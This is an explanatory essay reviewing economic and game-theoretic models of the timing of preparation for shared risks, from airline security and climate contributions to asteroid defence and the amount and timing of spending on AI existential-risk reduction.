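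In their numerical example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb at its own check-in, and a 10% chance of passing one on to the other airline. An explosion costs 1,000. If the other airline screens, screening saves 20% of 1,000, or 200. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, because one time in ten a transferred bomb destroys the plane anyway. In general, with *p* for the first probability, *q* for the second, *L* for the loss and *c* for the cost of screening, screening is dominant only if

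***c* < *pL*(1 − *q*)**

An airline on its own should screen whenever the cost *c* is below *pL*. This condition becomes harder to meet when there is a second airline that doesn't screen. With the paper's numbers, the kind of game the airlines are playing depends only on *c*.

| Cost of screening | Best choice for each airline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 180 | Screen, whatever the other does | Both screen |
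| 180 to 200 | Do the same as the other | Both screen or neither does |
| 200 to 280 | Don't screen, whatever the other does | Neither screens, though both would gain if both did |
| Above 280 | Don't screen, whatever the other does | Neither screens, and neither would gain if both did |

In Kunreuther and Heal's example with two airlines, screening costs each airline 185. If both screen, each loses only that amount, rather than the 280 it would expect to lose if neither did. But an airline that expects the other not to screen has no reason to screen either. A fine of just over 5 for not screening would make screening a dominant strategy.

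Adding airlines hardly matters, because a bomb explodes only once and a given bag reaches only one other plane. With ten airlines, screening is dominant if it costs less than 180.9. Adding computers to a network matters much more, because a virus that gets into one machine can spread to all of them. With the same probabilities, their formula makes protection dominant only if it costs less than about 77 with ten computers, or about 1 with fifty. In a very large network, protecting your own machine is never dominant if it costs anything.

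The same dependence means that a few players can sometimes lead the rest to follow. With ten airlines and a cost of 185, the formula implies that once three airlines screen, each of the other seven gains by screening too. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could start the process by requiring its members to screen. Airlines that already screen could also refuse bags from those that don't.

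Other people's protection can also reduce the reason to prepare. If everyone else has a vaccine against a disease that spreads only between people, you have nobody to catch it from. Identical people may then make different choices in equilibrium, with some getting the vaccine and others relying on them. A visible burglar alarm instead sends the burglar to a neighbour's house, which gives the neighbour more reason to buy one. Hidden protection, such as the LoJack tracking device for cars, helps other people because thieves can't see which cars have it and so are deterred from stealing cars in general. Kunreuther and Heal cite an estimate by Ayres and Levitt that LoJack buyers receive less than a tenth of the total benefit.

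Securing advanced AI systems against theft is probably more like the computer network example than the vaccine example. A company gains less from guarding its own system if thieves can take an equally dangerous one from a competitor. Securing systems early may therefore be good for the industry as a whole, but worthwhile for an individual company only if its competitors do it too.

### A simulation of shared danger

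The airlines choose only once, so their game can't show whether paying early is better than paying late. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) simulates a game in which players can pay in each of several rounds to help avert a shared loss.

Most of their simulations have two players and up to four rounds. Each player starts with some wealth and can put part of what remains into a common pot each round. The more money the pot contains, the lower the chance of a loss. A loss takes a fixed share of each player's remaining wealth, and in many of the simulations that share is everything. Money paid early stays in the pot, so it also reduces the risk in later rounds.

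The researchers tried four relationships between the pot and the risk. In the simplest, every extra dollar reduces the chance of a loss by the same amount. In another, the first payments barely reduce the risk, but it drops steeply once the pot reaches about half of the players' initial wealth. They also varied whether the loss could occur in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in one chosen at random.

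The 100 players in the simulation follow fixed rules rather than reasoning about their choices. Each player's rule sets how much to pay in each round, depending on how much the pot already contains. In every generation, the computer runs 1,000 games between randomly chosen players. Players who end up with more wealth leave more copies of their rule in the next generation, with occasional random changes. The simulation runs for many generations, and the researchers report what players pay on average.

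When a loss could occur in every round, the players contributed most in the first. When it could occur only in the first round, they contributed only in that round. When it could occur only in the last round, they either spread their contributions evenly or, if the risk had a sharp threshold, waited and contributed just before the possible loss. Abou Chakra and colleagues conclude that waiting succeeds only if players know when they must contribute and their contributions can eliminate the risk. Otherwise, acting quickly does better. This held both when one player started with four times the other's wealth and when a loss took only part of the players' wealth, so early contributions can be worthwhile even if the danger isn't catastrophic.

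Paying early has two advantages in this model. A dollar paid in the first of four rounds can reduce the risk in all four, while a dollar paid in the last round can reduce it only once. As one of the journal's referees pointed out, paying early also costs the player less in expectation, because a player who keeps the money may lose it before the next chance to contribute. If there is a 50% chance of losing everything in the first round, a dollar paid at the start costs only 50 cents of expected wealth.

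The model leaves out most of the reasons to wait in Pindyck's examples. Players never learn that the danger is smaller than they feared, and protection never gets cheaper or better. They don't know when the loss will strike, and waiting doesn't help them find out. So the simulation is evidence that an uncertain date favours acting early when there is nothing to learn by waiting. It doesn't test early action against waiting for information.

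Acting immediately is not a dominant strategy in the game either, because a player's best payment depends on what the other player pays. Abou Chakra and colleagues derive this for a single round in which players can lose everything and each dollar reduces the risk equally. If both start with wealth *W* and the other player pays *c*, the best response is to pay (*W* − *c*)/2. That is half of one's wealth if the other pays nothing, a quarter if the other pays half, and nothing if the other pays everything.

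Under the same formula, players still free-ride. In equilibrium each pays a third of their initial wealth, which leaves a two-thirds chance of losing everything, so each expects to keep 22% of that wealth. If both paid half, each would expect to keep 25%. Extended to eight players, the formula gives a payment of only a ninth each and an 89% chance of disaster. The researchers found that repeated danger weakens this effect of group size, but they ran most of their simulations with pairs, whereas nearly 200 countries take part in climate negotiations.

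The evidence is also weakest for the case most important to the claim in the paper's title, a single loss at an unknown time. The text presents this case as a reason to act quickly, while a caption describes the result as "qualitatively similar to the last round scenario". A referee added that the total danger differs between the scenarios, which makes it hard to compare a possible loss in every round with one in a random round. The researchers replied that they hadn't tried to keep expected losses equal because they were mainly interested in when people contribute.

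A referee also objected that most people already accept the need for early action on climate change, and that the hard part is getting countries to cooperate. The referee asked what would happen if actual people played the game, a question for laboratory experiments. The researchers made a much more modest claim in their reply than in their title. They said that a theoretical study could show only that the risk scenario matters for the best behaviour, and that linking the result to specific behaviour in the real world would be an exaggeration.

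### Racing to be first

When players share protection, each would like someone else to pay for it first. An advantage to being first reverses this incentive and can destroy the option value of waiting. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) adds a second firm to the kind of model that McDonald and Siegel used.

Suppose a factory costs $100 million and the interest rate is 4%, so the factory breaks even if it earns $4 million a year. Its income has no expected growth but typically fluctuates by 20% a year. A firm with no rivals should wait to build until the income would be $8 million a year, when the factory is worth twice its cost. Now suppose two firms can each build a factory, and each would earn half as much if both did.

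The second firm to invest has no rival left to get in ahead of it, so it waits until a single factory would earn $16 million, which makes its own half $8 million. The first firm would also like to wait until the income is $8 million. But if it plans to do that, its rival can invest slightly sooner and have the market to itself for a while, so the first firm has to invest sooner still, and so on. The firms stop trying to invest before each other when going first is worth no more than going second. With these figures, that happens at $5.3 million, according to the equation in Mason and Weeds's paper.

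| | First firm invests at | Second firm invests at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rival | $8 million | — |
| Two firms share the market | $5.3 million | $16 million |
| The first firm keeps the whole market | $4 million | Never |

In the last row, the undercutting continues to the break-even point, and the option value of waiting is gone. Mason and Weeds write that pre-emption "decreases and may even eliminate" that value. In their model, greater uncertainty can even lead the first firm to invest earlier, if the second firm's arrival benefits the first. For example, a second shop on a street might attract more customers to both.

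The race gives each firm a reason to move early, but that doesn't make moving early good for the two firms together. Mason and Weeds find that the first firm invests sooner than is best for the two combined, because it ignores the effect on its rival. Similarly, an AI company that says it must build a system now or lose its place may be right about its own interests, but it doesn't follow that the public benefits from the hurry.

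Rivalry is a reason to prepare early only when the preparation secures something a rival could otherwise take, such as scarce equipment or a limited number of experts. A government funding a vaccine that every country will be free to copy loses little by going second. It may wait longer than it would if no other government could fund the vaccine, hoping that another will pay.

### Saving for a larger share

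Households could end up in a similar race if they expected AI to take over their work. In most models of saving, people save to spend later. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), they also save because wealth may determine who controls AI labour and receives the income that workers used to earn.

In the model, transformative AI arrives at an unknown date and replaces all human labour at once. The total amount of labour stays the same, so households compete for shares of a fixed quantity. In the main version, a household with 10% more wealth than another when the technology arrives gets 10% more AI labour. Suppose two households with $100,000 each will divide $1 million of AI income this way. If one saves an extra $10,000, its share rises from 50% to 52.4%, a gain of about $24,000. If both save the extra money, each still gets half.

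Maresca takes the chance that the technology arrives in each year from two sets of forecasts, one by researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Once it arrives, productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year. The table gives the interest rate on one-year loans in the first year after households form these expectations.

| How households share AI labour | Cotra's forecast | Metaculus forecast |
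| --- | --- | --- |
| Wealth makes no difference | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| In proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| Strongly in favour of the wealthiest | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise because only capital, such as a stake in a business, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. A household that lends money instead of investing it in capital gives up part of that share, so it wants a higher interest rate in return.

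The contest also reverses the effect of expected growth on saving. If wealth doesn't affect the division, households that expect rapid growth save less, and for the first 5 to 12 years they run down their capital, because they expect to be much richer later. If shares are proportional to wealth, they begin by saving about 80% of the economy's output. All the households are identical, so none ends up with a larger share, and Maresca describes the result as a form of prisoner's dilemma. The extra saving builds productive capital, but households would be better off if they could all agree to save less.

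Maresca admits that a savings rate of 80% is extreme. The direction of the effect seems more believable than its size. Every household in the model holds the same beliefs, taken from people who follow AI closely, while most real households probably expect life to go on much as before. The model also leaves out borrowing limits and the possibility of gradual automation.

Even in the model, heavy saving is a Nash equilibrium, which is weaker than a dominant strategy. Maresca shows that each household's saving is best when the others save the same amount, but not that it is best whatever they do. The incentive to save also depends on the rule for dividing AI income. If households were confident that a government would share that income equally, they would not need to compete for it by saving.

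### Protection that creates a new danger

Some preparations give other people a new way to do harm. In 1994, scientists and weapons laboratories were discussing how to defend the Earth from asteroids, and the leading proposal was to push a threatening asteroid off course with a series of nuclear explosions. That year, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

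Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the next century at about one in 5,000. Astronomers would probably discover a dangerous asteroid decades or even centuries before it struck, leaving time to build a defence. Waiting would therefore sacrifice almost no safety, and later technology would probably be cheaper and safer. But building the defence early would immediately create a risk of misuse, which they thought was unknown but probably much higher than the risk of an impact. They also doubted that any international controls could be reliable enough.

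Their argument resembles the case where preparation trains a technology's future builders, since in both cases preparing changes the odds of the disaster. Here the change depends on what other people decide to do with the new capability. Unlike the natural danger, a dictator or a terrorist might respond to the existence of a deflection system.

Comets are the exception to the long warning time, because they can approach from beyond the outermost planets with only a few months' notice. Sagan and Ostro thought they might account for as much as a quarter of the serious danger. Comparing lead time with warning time therefore favours starting early on a defence against comets. But even a system that could stop every comet would prevent a disaster that has only about a one in 20,000 chance of happening per century. If the system raised the chance of an equally bad disaster through misuse by more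 than that, it would do more harm than good. Sagan and Ostro also thought the world could not then afford an adequate defence against comets.

The likelihood of misuse is still debated. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* presents the risk as less worrying than Sagan did. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* revisits his dilemma after NASA's DART mission, which changed the orbit of the small asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it.

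Sagan and Ostro supported a $300 million survey with six telescopes that would find more than 95% of the potentially threatening asteroids at least a kilometre wide within 30 years. The survey would provide the warning that makes it safe to postpone building a deflection system. It also carried some risk, because a nearly complete catalogue would make it much easier to find an asteroid suitable for use as a weapon. But nobody could use the catalogue that way without the means to move an asteroid, so the case for buying telescopes early was much stronger than the case for building the deflection system early.

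## Numerical estimates for AI safety: how much to spend and when

Several researchers have made numerical estimates of the danger from AI and calculated how much to spend on reducing it, and when. They have no record like the one astronomers use to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact, which comes from counting craters and asteroids.

### The price of a 1% risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones bases his main estimate on the value of protecting people alive today. He leaves out the enormous number of people who might live in the future, although arguments for large spending on AI safety often appeal to them. He starts from the value that American government agencies place on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth having, which is about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is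 worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year. Jones concludes that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile if the spending works.

Jones considers a 1% risk conservative. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. He also points to COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response, though he admits this may not have been the right amount.

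The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Actual spending may remove only part of the risk, or none of it, so Jones builds a model that accounts for how effective the spending is.

### What the money achieves

In the model, a society spends a share *x* of its GDP each year for *T* years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Jones's formula for the chance of extinction can be written as

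***δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × [1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^(*Tx*)]**

- *δ*₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything. In Jones's main case it is 1%.
- *φ* is the share of that danger that unlimited spending could remove, which he sets at 50%.
- *ξ* is the share of the removable danger that a full year's GDP would remove, also 50%.
- *T* is 10 years.

Society chooses *x* by weighing the consumption it gives up now against a better chance of surviving to enjoy the future. In the main case, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Over ten years, that adds up to 1.58 times annual GDP and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

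The first dollar buys safety worth about $4.20 in this case, because the danger is large and nobody has yet made the easy reductions in risk. Each further dollar buys less, and society stops spending on safety when the next dollar would be worth more as consumption. The table shows how the answer changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. The first-dollar values and the three rows with no spending come from applying Jones's formula.

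| | Value of the first dollar | Best yearly spending | Chance of extinction left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main case | $4.20 | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| Danger starts at 2% | $8.50 | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Danger starts at 0.5% | $2.10 | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Danger starts at 0.1% | $0.40 | 0% | 0.10% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable danger | $9.80 | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% | $1.40 | 7.2% | 0.93% |
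| A year's GDP removes 10% | $0.60 | 0% | 1% |
| Only 20% of the danger is removable | $1.70 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Only 10% of the danger is removable | $0.80 | 0% | 1% |

Society should spend nothing if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With the other inputs as in the main case, that happens if the danger starts below about 0.24%, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable danger. These limits are like the threshold probability in the simplest payoff table. Above them, better methods don't always justify more spending. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable danger, society could spend less than in the main case and end up safer.

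Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The initial danger, for example, ranged from 0 to 2%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP (roughly $290 billion a year in the United States) in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the danger go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with no spending fell to 13%. Giving some weight to one future generation, as numerous as the people alive now, raised the average from 8.1% to 18.4%.

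This argument rests on expected value, and the main case shows how far it is from dominance. If 300 societies each faced a 1% danger and spent 15.8% of GDP a year, AI would have been harmless anyway in 297 of them and would kill everyone in two despite the spending. The spending would save only one society, and the other 299 would each give up more than a year and a half of GDP without benefit. Jones argues that saving the one is worth that price.

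The model leaves out late preparation, but Jones's formula gives an estimate of its effect. A society that did nothing for five years, and then chose the best plan for the remaining five, would spend about 14% of GDP a year and be left with a 0.81% chance of extinction instead of 0.67%. Waiting has no advantage here because nobody in the model learns anything during the first five years.

### Objections to the estimate

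In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises the paper's boldness but questions most of its inputs. He points out that people could see the deaths from COVID-19 and knew what they were giving up to prevent them, whereas it is much less clear what investing in AI safety would involve.

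Lashkari also compares two of Jones's own estimates. Jones first gives a rough calculation in which a 1% increase in spending reduces the danger by one ten-thousandth of its size, which implies that each person should pay around $1,000 a year. In the main case of the full model, the figure is nearly $14,000. Most of the difference arises because a 1% increase in spending reduces the danger about 27 times as much in the full model, and nobody has measured which level of effectiveness is closer to the truth.

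The survey of AI researchers may also be unreliable, because people tend to exaggerate small probabilities and the wording of a question can influence the answer. Lashkari quotes Dietterich, a former president of the AI research association AAAI, who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people worried about extinction. These problems matter more for the simulations that assume a danger of up to 10% than for Jones's main case, which assumes one well below the survey's medians.

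Another difficulty is that Jones treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect development, and Jones's *x* doesn't include the benefits lost if development is delayed.

Lashkari also asks what people should do if they don't trust any single set of probabilities. One rule is to choose the plan that does best under the worst probabilities they find credible. If they doubt only the size of the danger and think it could be 2%, they should spend 23.2% of GDP. But if they also find it credible that the spending achieves nothing, the worst case for every plan is that the money is wasted, so under this rule they should spend nothing. The rule therefore supports safety spending only for people who are already confident that it works.

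*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. If it often had reason to leave people alone, the danger would be smaller. Jones doesn't derive the 1% from any account of how AI would behave, so his model can't settle whether it would have such reasons.

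Jones's calculation also treats everyone who benefits from the spending as a single decision-maker. Suppose that four equally rich countries share the danger, that spending by any one of them protects them all, and that halving the removable part of the danger would take a year of their combined GDP. If they decide together, each should spend 15.8% of its GDP, as in the main case. A country that cares only about its own people and expects the other three to spend nothing should spend about 1.5%. If all four care only about their own people, Jones's formula gives an equilibrium in which each spends about 0.6%, because each relies partly on the others' spending.

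### Which work to do first

Money for AI safety can pay for very different things, some of which stay useful longer than others. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gives one reason to work later and four to work sooner.

The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then find that another kind matters more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

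Ord gives four reasons to work sooner. The first is *course setting*, or checking whether people are working on the right things. A correction is worth more if it comes before they have spent years going the wrong way. The second is *self-improvement*, such as education or a better-run organisation, because people who improve early can use their new abilities for longer. The third is *growth*, which means using today's effort to get more effort later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. The fourth is that some projects have *serial depth*, where each stage has to wait for the one before, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord is least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knows of suggest a lead of only a couple of years.

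He concludes that people should begin with general resources and a sense of direction, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He guesses that research on specific dangers could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He makes an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real, or that gives the field enough academic standing to attract others.

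So early preparation can be worthwhile for one kind of work but not for another in the same year. The advice also depends on how much time is left. When Ord wrote, expert surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 100 times as large in 25 years, but only 2.5 times as large in five. A short timeline therefore removes most of the advantage of growth and makes nearsightedness less of a problem.

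### Preparing for the less likely date

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to prepare mainly for AI arriving soon, even if you think it will probably arrive in the distant future. Many people will have time to prepare for a late arrival, but only those working now can prepare for an early one.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem of AI safety is, even to within a factor of ten. He argues that the chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One extra researcher therefore helps ten times as much on a problem that will get a tenth of the work.

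He compares an early arrival, within 20 years, with a late one, 20 to 70 years away. For work that has no effect on how much others do later, the comparison is

**value of work for an early arrival ÷ value of work for a late arrival = *P* × *N* × *R***

- *P* is how likely an early arrival is compared with a late one.
- *N* is how useful today's work would be for an early arrival compared with a late one, which allows for nearsightedness.
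- *R* is how much work the late problem will have received by the time people need a solution, compared with the early one.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22 for *P*, 1.5 for *N* and 10 for *R*, so the ratio is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra hour of work on an early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on a late arrival, even though a late arrival was more than four times as likely. The advantage would disappear if the late problem received only three times as much work as the early one.

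The result reverses if work attracts more work. Cotton-Barratt considers the case where effort on each problem grows exponentially, so that anyone who adds 1% to the work done so far also adds 1% to the total at every later date. The ratio is then *P* multiplied by *H*, where *H* is the ratio of work already done on the late problem to work already done on the early one. The median for *H* was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at a late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as work aimed at an early one. Cotton-Barratt designed the two calculations to err in opposite directions and thinks the truth lies between them. He draws only the weak conclusion that people should probably give more attention to an early arrival than they did in 2015.

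His odds date from 2015. If an early arrival is at least as likely as a late one, and the other medians are unchanged, the ratios become at least 15 and 3, and both calculations favour preparing for an early arrival. Cotton-Barratt assumes from the start that AI safety work has high expected value, so the calculations were not meant to show that preparing is better than not preparing. He also leaves out the possibility that AI takes more than 70 years to arrive.

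He also explains why people may neglect the possibility that AI arrives early. A 1% chance of AI arriving soon may be a reasonable estimate today, but if AI doesn't arrive, that chance will look close to zero in hindsight. It is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste afterwards.

### How fast to spend a fund

A foundation with money for AI safety can spend it now, or invest it and spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) looks for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of AGI going well. It treats all donors as one funder, who can buy *research* (the knowledge and people needed to make AGI safe) or *influence* over the companies and governments that develop it.

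The model tracks three stocks. With most of Cook's preferred inputs filled in, the yearly changes are

- money: *M*′ = *rM* − *x*ᵣ − *x*ᵢ
- research: *R*′ = *x*ᵣ^0.3 − 0.03*R*
- influence: *I*′ = *c* × *x*ᵢ^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Here *r* is the growth rate of unspent money, and *x*ᵣ and *x*ᵢ are the amounts spent on research and influence each year. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years. The factor *c* falls over time because more and more groups compete for influence.

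The exponents, 0.3 and 0.2, make rapid spending less effective. Spending $1 billion on research in one year produces only about twice as much as spending $100 million. Spreading the $1 billion evenly over ten years produces about five times as much as spending it in one, before allowing for research going out of date. The three-act table shows this disadvantage of late preparation only as a single higher figure.

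Research and influence combine into a level of *preparedness*, *S*, and the chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment is

***Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))**

This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness adds most to the chance of success when that chance is about even, and little when success is very unlikely or nearly certain. One more unit adds nearly three times as much at 50% as it does at 10%, and about 250 times as much as it does at 0.1%. The constants *l* and *S*₀ set the curve's steepness and midpoint. Cook and Corlouer then average *Q* over all the dates when AGI might arrive, giving slightly less weight to later dates because another catastrophe might come first.

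The table gives the approximate share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The three levels of difficulty correspond to 25%, 10% and 4% chances of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Donors were spending at most 3% a year at the time, less than in any of the nine schedules. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near, because the funder has no time to build up the fund. It is a reason to spend more slowly if AGI is far off, because today's money would barely change the chance of success. The funder does better to let the fund grow and spend it later, when it is large enough for additional spending to raise that chance sharply.

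The choice of schedule also matters much less when there is plenty of time. With a problem of medium difficulty and an even chance of AGI by 2030, the best schedule does 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year. With a hard problem and an even chance by 2050, it does less than 2% better.

Cook and Corlouer find that saving can be the better choice even when AGI will probably come soon. This holds when success is very unlikely now but the funder could reach the steep part of the curve within a few decades. The funder must also care nearly as much about distant success as about success today, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. Such a funder is betting that AGI will arrive late, though this is less likely, because an early arrival is probably hopeless. When influence is essential and either fades fast or will soon become expensive, the funder should spend quickly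 even if AGI is probably far away.

### A warning just before arrival

Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm" to the model, a short period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. The alarm increases how much the funder should spend before it sounds, although a reliable warning seems like a reason to save money until then. An alarm that allows the funder to spend 10% of the fund in the last six months raises the model's measure of success by 36%, and one that allows 20% in the last year raises it by 56%.

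The assumptions about the final months help to explain this. Cook guesses that doubling spending in those months would produce only about 4% more research, because few people would have the access and skill to do useful work. But doubling the research done beforehand would raise output in those months by 23%, because existing research would make last-minute work more productive. In this model, early preparation therefore does more than substitute for late preparation. The result would differ for preparations that are easy to buy in a hurry.

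### Why earlier calculations favoured saving

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses an older and simpler model, which gives much lower spending rates. If the median arrival date for AGI is about 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3% of the fund a year. If the median is within a decade, the rate is 5%. If it is 100 years away, the funder should spend nothing for the first 50 years.

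One reason for the difference is that the funder in this model also values money left over after AGI arrives. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the funder did best by spending a much larger share each decade. Cook and Corlouer's funder likewise cares only about the success of AGI. A foundation that could also use its money against malaria gives up more by spending it on AI safety, and should spend more slowly than their table suggests.

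The model was also applied to people's time instead of money. If recruiting increases the workforce by 20% a year and there is an even chance of AGI by 2050, then under the model everyone should work on recruitment until 2050 and only then begin research. This plan takes Ord's argument for growth to an extreme. It would leave nobody doing safety research if AGI came in 2040, and it does not account for his point that a field needs some research to attract people.

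### Inputs from 2022

Cook and Corlouer published their recommendations in October 2022, and two important inputs changed soon afterwards. They estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, had about $32 billion, and they assumed that at least $4 billion would go to AI risk. But $17 billion of the total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. Without his money, the same method gives an AI safety fund about half as large. In their test, halving the fund lowers the measure of success by 31%.

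Forecasters have also brought their dates forward since Cook and Corlouer cited a median of 2040 from the forecasting site Metaculus. A small fund is a reason to save, because it can't yet reach the steep part of the curve, but an earlier arrival is a reason to spend. For a problem of medium difficulty, moving the date by which arrival has an even chance from 18 years away to eight raises the best spending rate from about 12% to about 30%.

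A larger problem with applying the model today is that it leaves out safety research that universities and others besides the funder pay for. Cook and Corlouer consider this its biggest weakness. The omission does no harm if others do very little research, but the funder's own schedule hardly matters if they do a great deal.

### Hedging across dates

Most of these calculations begin with a median date, which doesn't show how uncertain forecasters are. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2038, but his 80% range is from 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, gives an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050 for AI that matches top human experts at almost everything. Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range instead of picking the date they find most convincing.

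He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear would be a mistake, because it probably won't clear until the changes have begun, and by then only crude responses will be possible. He expects slow measures, such as passing laws or training specialists, to take longer than the warning time.

Ord recommends that governments and academics do more to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, because the world would be least prepared for it then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are planning mainly for an early arrival. That would lead them to neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field.

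His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only 20%. If writing the book was by far the best option before, it still is. He guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to produce results would remain the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

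This conclusion depends on his forecast. One reader replied that there was a 50% chance AI would be able to do all of AI research within five years. If that is the deadline, the book loses half its value. The reader also argued that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. A safety test for today's systems might still help in 2040, but a new research field that needs ten years to grow can't help in 2028. But Ord warns that plans built around today's governments and leading companies may be useless by 2035.

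### Leaving work to later AI

If AI systems will soon do research far faster than people can, some of today's preparatory work will be easy to do later, which gives people a new reason to postpone it. Cotton-Barratt and two co-authors make this case in *Which questions can't we punt?* (to "punt" a question is to leave it for later). They focus on strategy, meaning research into how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI.

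They expect the capacity for such research to grow to 100 times its current level, perhaps in about five years, though they allow anything from 1.5 to 15. Work done today could then be worth very little unless it helps before that point or brings it closer. They would leave most questions about dividing space, or designing laws for living alongside superintelligent AI, until AI can help answer them. They think people should concentrate now on decisions that will arise sooner, such as which political checks and balances will stop working as AI takes over more jobs, and which kinds of work to automate first.

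Ord replied with a calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, making today's work almost worthless. AI might not do that much in time, perhaps because the answer turns out to be urgent or because AI is slower to improve at this kind of thinking. The expected value of working on the question today then falls to about half. With a 90% chance of help from AI, it falls to about a tenth.

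Even a fall by half may not change what a particular person should do, since the best project on one question is often more than twice as good as the best project on another. For a whole field, Ord assumes, as Cotton-Barratt did in 2015, that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the work already done. The field should then divide its effort in proportion to the chance that each question will need human work. If 30 researchers have two equally important questions, one certain to need human work and one with a 50% chance of being taken over by AI, 20 should work on the first and 10 on the second. If AI had a 90% chance of taking over the second question, a field of 11 researchers should put 10 on the first and one on the second.

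Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but thought that the chance of AI helping would exceed 90% for some questions. He suggested that people before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have predicted that there would be far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. He also argued that people who work on a question in case AI doesn't help should plan for a world in which it hasn't helped, where their work might have more or less influence than usual. Ord doubted that the chance would often exceed 90%. For example, the AI tools might not be available to the people who need them, or those people might need the answer early enough to persuade others.

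This is the wait calculation for starships applied to research, and it likewise requires the faster, later effort to be ready in time. Starting earlier can be worse for one question and essential for another, so preparing early is no more reliable as a general rule than waiting.

### How much depends on guesses

Cotton-Barratt's medians come from a few colleagues at one institute, who disagreed widely. Eight estimated the relative odds of an early and a late arrival, and their answers ranged from 0.17 to 1.7. He had five estimates for each of the other inputs, and those for how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining all the lowest estimates gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153, compared with 3.3 for the medians. He acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the advice.

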